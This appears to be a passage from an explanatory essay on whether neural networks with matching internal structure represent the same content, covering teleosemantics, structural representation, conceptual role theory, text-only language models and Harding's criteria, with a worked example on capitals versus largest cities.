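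The regular code's one advantage is that it can give content to a dance that no bee has performed. Its rule is that the distance equals 300 metres divided by the number of waggles, so six waggles would mean 50 metres. The scrambled code is only a list, so it assigns no distance to six waggles.

For a neural network, training and people's decisions about which networks to keep take the place of evolution. The months and pitches networks had numerically identical training, so training gave them the same function unless the source of the data matters. They could still acquire different functions later if one company kept the months network because its schedules were right and another kept the pitches network because its chords were right.

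Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment is a well-known problem for teleosemantics. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate walks to Davidson's house and appears to write philosophy. But he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so none of his states has a function. Teleosemantics therefore implies that he isn't thinking about anything, which many people find hard to believe.

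A network could also be a Swampman, if a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of the trained months network. This network would do every sum correctly, but according to teleosemantics it would represent nothing. (A copy of the trained network's file would be different, since someone made it because of what the original could do.) A defender of teleosemantics can accept this result by arguing that content is supposed to explain success, and the duplicate succeeds by luck. Shea's later theory makes the result easier to accept because, as Williams explains, it also allows functions to come from learning and from what a behaviour contributes to a system's own persistence. Swampman could then begin to acquire functions once his behaviour had helped to keep him alive.

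### A match that the system uses

Shea makes an exception for cases like a map of Oxford. Someone who measures routes on the map to find the shortest succeeds because the distances on paper match those on the ground. If a printer moved the dots around at random, she would choose bad routes even if she still knew which place each dot stood for. The bees, by contrast, could use a scrambled code just as well, as long as they all knew it.

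Shea developed this idea in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). In his summary, representations have an exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation or correspondence, and take part in internal processes that serve a task. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2017 that structural matches can be causally relevant to success in this way, and that this distinguishes structural matches from detectors.

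Williams divides the requirement of exploitation into two parts. First, later processing must be sensitive to the relation among the internal states. For example, slight differences in colour among the neurons in someone's brain might match a pattern in her surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to the neurons' colour, so the match is not exploited. Second, success at a task must depend on how good the match is. Distances between the states of a frog's brain could by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help the frog catch flies.

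Rats are a more realistic example. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite each other. In several models of route planning, the rat uses these connections to find a short path to its goal. If these models are right, the match between the connections and the distances between locations explains why the rat reaches its goal.

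The months and pitches networks would pass the test of sensitivity. If a researcher shuffled the twelve points on the circle and relabelled the inputs and outputs to match, a half turn would usually no longer add six. A network that looked up its answers in a table could work with any arrangement. Whether the circle represents months or pitches then depends on the task. Its match with the calendar explains success in the scheduling program, and its match with the scale explains success in the synthesiser. The same test rules out the calendar circle in Llama as an explanation of how the model adds, because the adding step doesn't use it.

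Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, objects that structural representations cannot be distinguished from simple detectors and occur even in plants. Artiga (2024), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, illustrates the problem with a cricket that listens for bats. Suppose a cell in its ear is on when there is ultrasound and off when there isn't. The cell fires 50 times faster when it is on than when it is off, and the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary noise. The relation between the two firing rates thus corresponds to the relation between the two sound frequencies, and this correspondence helps the cricket escape.

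Artiga thinks a stricter definition can exclude this cell, because the cricket uses the two states but not the relation between them. However, he suspects that the explanation may then come from such extra conditions rather than from the structural match. That is a problem for anyone who treats a structural match as the criterion for genuine representation. It matters less for comparing networks, since a researcher can check directly whether each network uses the relation.

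Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, add the condition that a representational mechanism must be able to evaluate its information, for example by detecting an inconsistency between two sources. A typewriter responds to what someone types but cannot detect whether it is true. The months network has only one source for each month and nothing to compare it with, so by this standard it would probably represent nothing.

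### A web of internal relations

Conceptual role theories hold that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, so they come closest to supporting the inference from shared structure to shared concepts. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue on this basis that language models probably capture important parts of meaning.

They first question the assumption that meaning comes from reference. "Justice" has no obvious object to refer to, and nobody has seen an aphid-sized accordion, but we understand both phrases. A list of objects also doesn't explain what we know about postage stamps. We could recognise stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or scents that intelligent ants use as stamps. These all share the same role, since someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. When people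 started to pay by credit card, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps that way, because the meaning of "stamp" is tied to that of "payment". On this view, we can pick out the objects because we know the right relations.

Piantadosi and Hill then argue that a model could learn these relations from text. People's concepts shape what they write, so text contains evidence about how those concepts are related, much as the moon's movements contain evidence about gravity. Such evidence can reveal more than one would expect. In 1980, physicists showed that a single series of measurements is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, often leaves the right space for a zinc ion even though its training never included one.

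If internal relations are sufficient to fix meaning, two networks with identical structure share all their meanings. But the structure must then distinguish every concept from every other, and in the months network it doesn't. The network's addition table and distances together have one nontrivial symmetry, which swaps February with December, so a strict conceptual role theory would give those two months the same meaning. A defender can reply that a language model represents many more relations between concepts. People write about Christmas in December and not in February, and a few such differences would break the symmetry.

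A rich web of relations helps less with the external gap, because a model trained on text by people who mean cat* would have the same web as one trained on our text. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others. But the relation between the word "cat" and cats is not a relation between internal states. If that relation counts as part of the word's role, two networks can have the same internal structure and still differ in meaning.

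Structure alone does not fix the meaning of logical words. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means AND only if it combines in the right way with the symbols for TRUE and FALSE. But as with the electronic gate, we can swap AND with OR and TRUE with FALSE, and every combination still comes out right. To choose between the readings, we have to know something else, such as which of the two values people aim for when they assert a sentence. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that conceptual role theories apply most naturally to logical words, which do not refer to things in the world, but still denies that a language model's "and" has any meaning.

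Much of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence also concerns the positions of words in activation space. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theories traditionally require sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. A model could place "stamp" near "letter" without drawing the right conclusions about either, so similar geometry is only part of the evidence that two models share a conceptual role.

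### Models trained only on text

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. Later, it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Its replies may seem sensible, but it has never seen a coconut and couldn't pick one out from other objects. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus does not understand the messages, and that a language model that learns only from text does not understand the text either.

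Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus lacks some parts of the concept, such as what a coconut looks like, but has others. People who didn't know that water is H₂O likewise had only part of the concept of water. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different reply by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024). We can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because we belong to a community with a history of using his name, and a model trained on that community's text may inherit reference in much the same way. On this view, two identical models would refer to different things if one were trained on text from speakers who mean cat and the other on text from speakers who mean cat*. In a 2022 survey, about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

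In his reply to Bender and Koller, Anders Søgaard appeals to structure. He attributes content about the world to the internal states of language models because those states correspond to parts of the world. For example, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on text respond similarly to the names of similar colours. The match with a standard model of colour perception was modest but statistically significant.

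Williams thinks this inference is too quick, even for someone who accepts that structure can ground content. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in patterns that partly reflect how the colours look. If a model learned only those patterns, its states would still match the colours, because they would match the text and the text matches the world. If the model's success depends only on the match with the text, the match with the colours is a by-product and doesn't ground content.

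The match with the world can ground content only if the model exploits it. This brings back the octopus problem, because a text-only model takes in and produces only text, and so seems to have no task in which colours or cities matter. Williams replies that we can describe the same performance in two ways. If the task is to name a country's capital, "Warsaw" is right for Poland because Warsaw is the capital. If the task is to predict the next word, it is right because people usually write "Warsaw" there. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, "Warsaw" would be the wrong capital but still the best prediction of the next word.

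Williams decides between these descriptions by looking at how the model was trained, as teleosemantics would suggest. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next word and rewards probable continuations whether or not they are true. Many models then get further training, in which people compare their answers for helpfulness and honesty. False answers tend to lose these comparisons because they are false, so producing true answers can become part of the model's task.

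This answers the challenge, but the line between the two stages is less sharp than Williams suggests. The feedback comes from people's opinions, usually through a second network trained to imitate them. If the raters hadn't heard about Kraków either, they would still reward "Warsaw", and one could then say that the model's task is to please the raters. Williams can reply that the raters usually prefer "Warsaw" because it is true, so the truth still helps explain what the model learned. But people also usually write "Warsaw" because it is true, so someone could make the same argument for pre-training.

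Even a model trained only to predict words might use internal states that match the world. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the real capitals and then alter the answer. Williams therefore proposes an experiment using countries where people mention another city more often than the capital, such as Sydney in Australia or Lagos in Nigeria. A researcher could adjust a model's states to match the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the word statistics instead, and see which change improves performance more. Performance would depend on the model's task, so she would measure probability for a purely pre-trained model and truth for one that people have also trained to give true answers.

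Existing experiments cover parts of this. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick (2024) found that some models turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector, and that adding the same vector to the state for "China" can produce "Beijing". This suggests that such models are sensitive to a relation between states, although the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) moved models' states away from the correct latitude and longitude of a city, and the models became worse at naming its country. As Williams points out, they did not compare this with the effect of disturbing the match to word statistics. They also scored purely pre-trained models on whether their answers were true, when on his account probability was the right measure.

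### Three criteria for comparing networks

Someone who wants to compare two networks does not have to wait for philosophers to agree on a theory. Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, collects three conditions that many theories share and turns them into tests. A network's states represent a property if they meet all of them:

- **Information.** The states carry information about the property.
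- **Use.** The network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** A state could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

A successful probe shows that a researcher can read a property from a network's state. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) emphasises that this does not establish that the network uses the property, since the rest of the network may ignore that state.

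To test whether the network uses information about the property, the researcher removes that information from a state, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. Removing the information and leaving the rest unchanged are both difficult because she doesn't know how the later layers use the state. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* therefore uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. If the later layers are linear, for example, the probes should be linear too. The change has to reduce what every such probe can extract about the property while leaving probes for other properties almost unaffected.

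The last requirement prevents false positives. To complete "The man with the children … at us" with "waves" rather than "wave", a model might represent whether each noun is singular or plural, and which noun the verb belongs to. If removing the first kind of information also damages the second, and the model then chooses the wrong verb form, the error doesn't show that it used the first. According to Williams and colleagues, Harding argues that one common method of erasing a property fails this requirement because it cannot separate the intended content from confounded content.

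Harding's misrepresentation criterion addresses the problem of error. In one of Harding's hypothetical cases, a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If she is right, changing the relevant state from "verb" to "noun" should correct the judgement. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers this criterion unnecessary for studying belief, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) considers it unnecessary more generally. The 2025 paper also objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a task, which makes the results of applying them less general.

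The tests are most useful for comparing two networks when the researcher applies them to several candidate properties in both. They can distinguish networks that receive the same inputs but respond to different properties of them. They cannot distinguish the months network from the pitches network, because Harding lets the researcher stipulate the task, and both networks pass for whichever label she gives the inputs, months or pitches.

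### Capitals and largest cities

Suppose two networks learn to tell whether a city is its country's capital. They receive facts about each city, including its population. The training set includes only countries whose largest city is the capital. Each network has a middle layer with a single unit, and answers "yes" if the unit is positive. In network A, the unit is +1 for capitals and −1 for other cities. In network B, it is +1 for a country's largest city and −1 for other cities.

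| Kind of city | Examples | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and largest | Paris, Lima, Cairo, London | +1 | +1 |
| Capital only | Canberra, Abuja, Ankara, Brasília | +1 | −1 |
| Largest only | Sydney, Lagos, Istanbul, São Paulo | −1 | +1 |
| Neither | Lyon, Cusco, Alexandria, Leeds | −1 | −1 |

On cities like those in training, from the first and last rows, the networks have identical states and a linear CKA of 1. A researcher might then test them only on the eight cities in the middle rows, where the properties come apart. The CKA is still 1, because B's values are the same as A's with the sign reversed and CKA ignores reflections. Only when she uses all sixteen cities does it fall to 0. (With one unit per network, CKA is the square of the correlation, and here the eight agreements cancel the eight disagreements.)

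Harding's criteria show the difference more directly. On the first and last rows, both units carry one bit of information about each property. On all sixteen cities, A's unit carries one bit about being a capital and none about being the largest city, while the reverse is true of B's. The test for use also needs all sixteen, because Harding requires the researcher to leave other properties unchanged, and on the training cities she can't erase information about capitals without also erasing information about size. Suppose she sets each network's unit to 0 on the full set and the network then guesses. A's accuracy at identifying capitals falls from 100 to 50 per cent, while B's stays at 50.

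B outputs "yes" for Sydney, and theories of content disagree about why this is a mistake. An informational theorist who considers all sixteen cities would say that B's unit correctly represents Sydney as the largest city, and that the rest of the network wrongly uses this as a sign that Sydney is the capital. A teleosemanticist could say that the unit misrepresents Sydney as a capital, because training reinforced "yes" for Paris based on a list of capitals that did not depend on size. Setting the unit to −1 would correct the output on either account, so this intervention cannot settle the disagreement.

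On the teleosemantic account, both units represent being a capital, so a researcher who applied the label for A's unit to B's would be right about the content. But she would be wrong to expect B's unit to be negative for Sydney.
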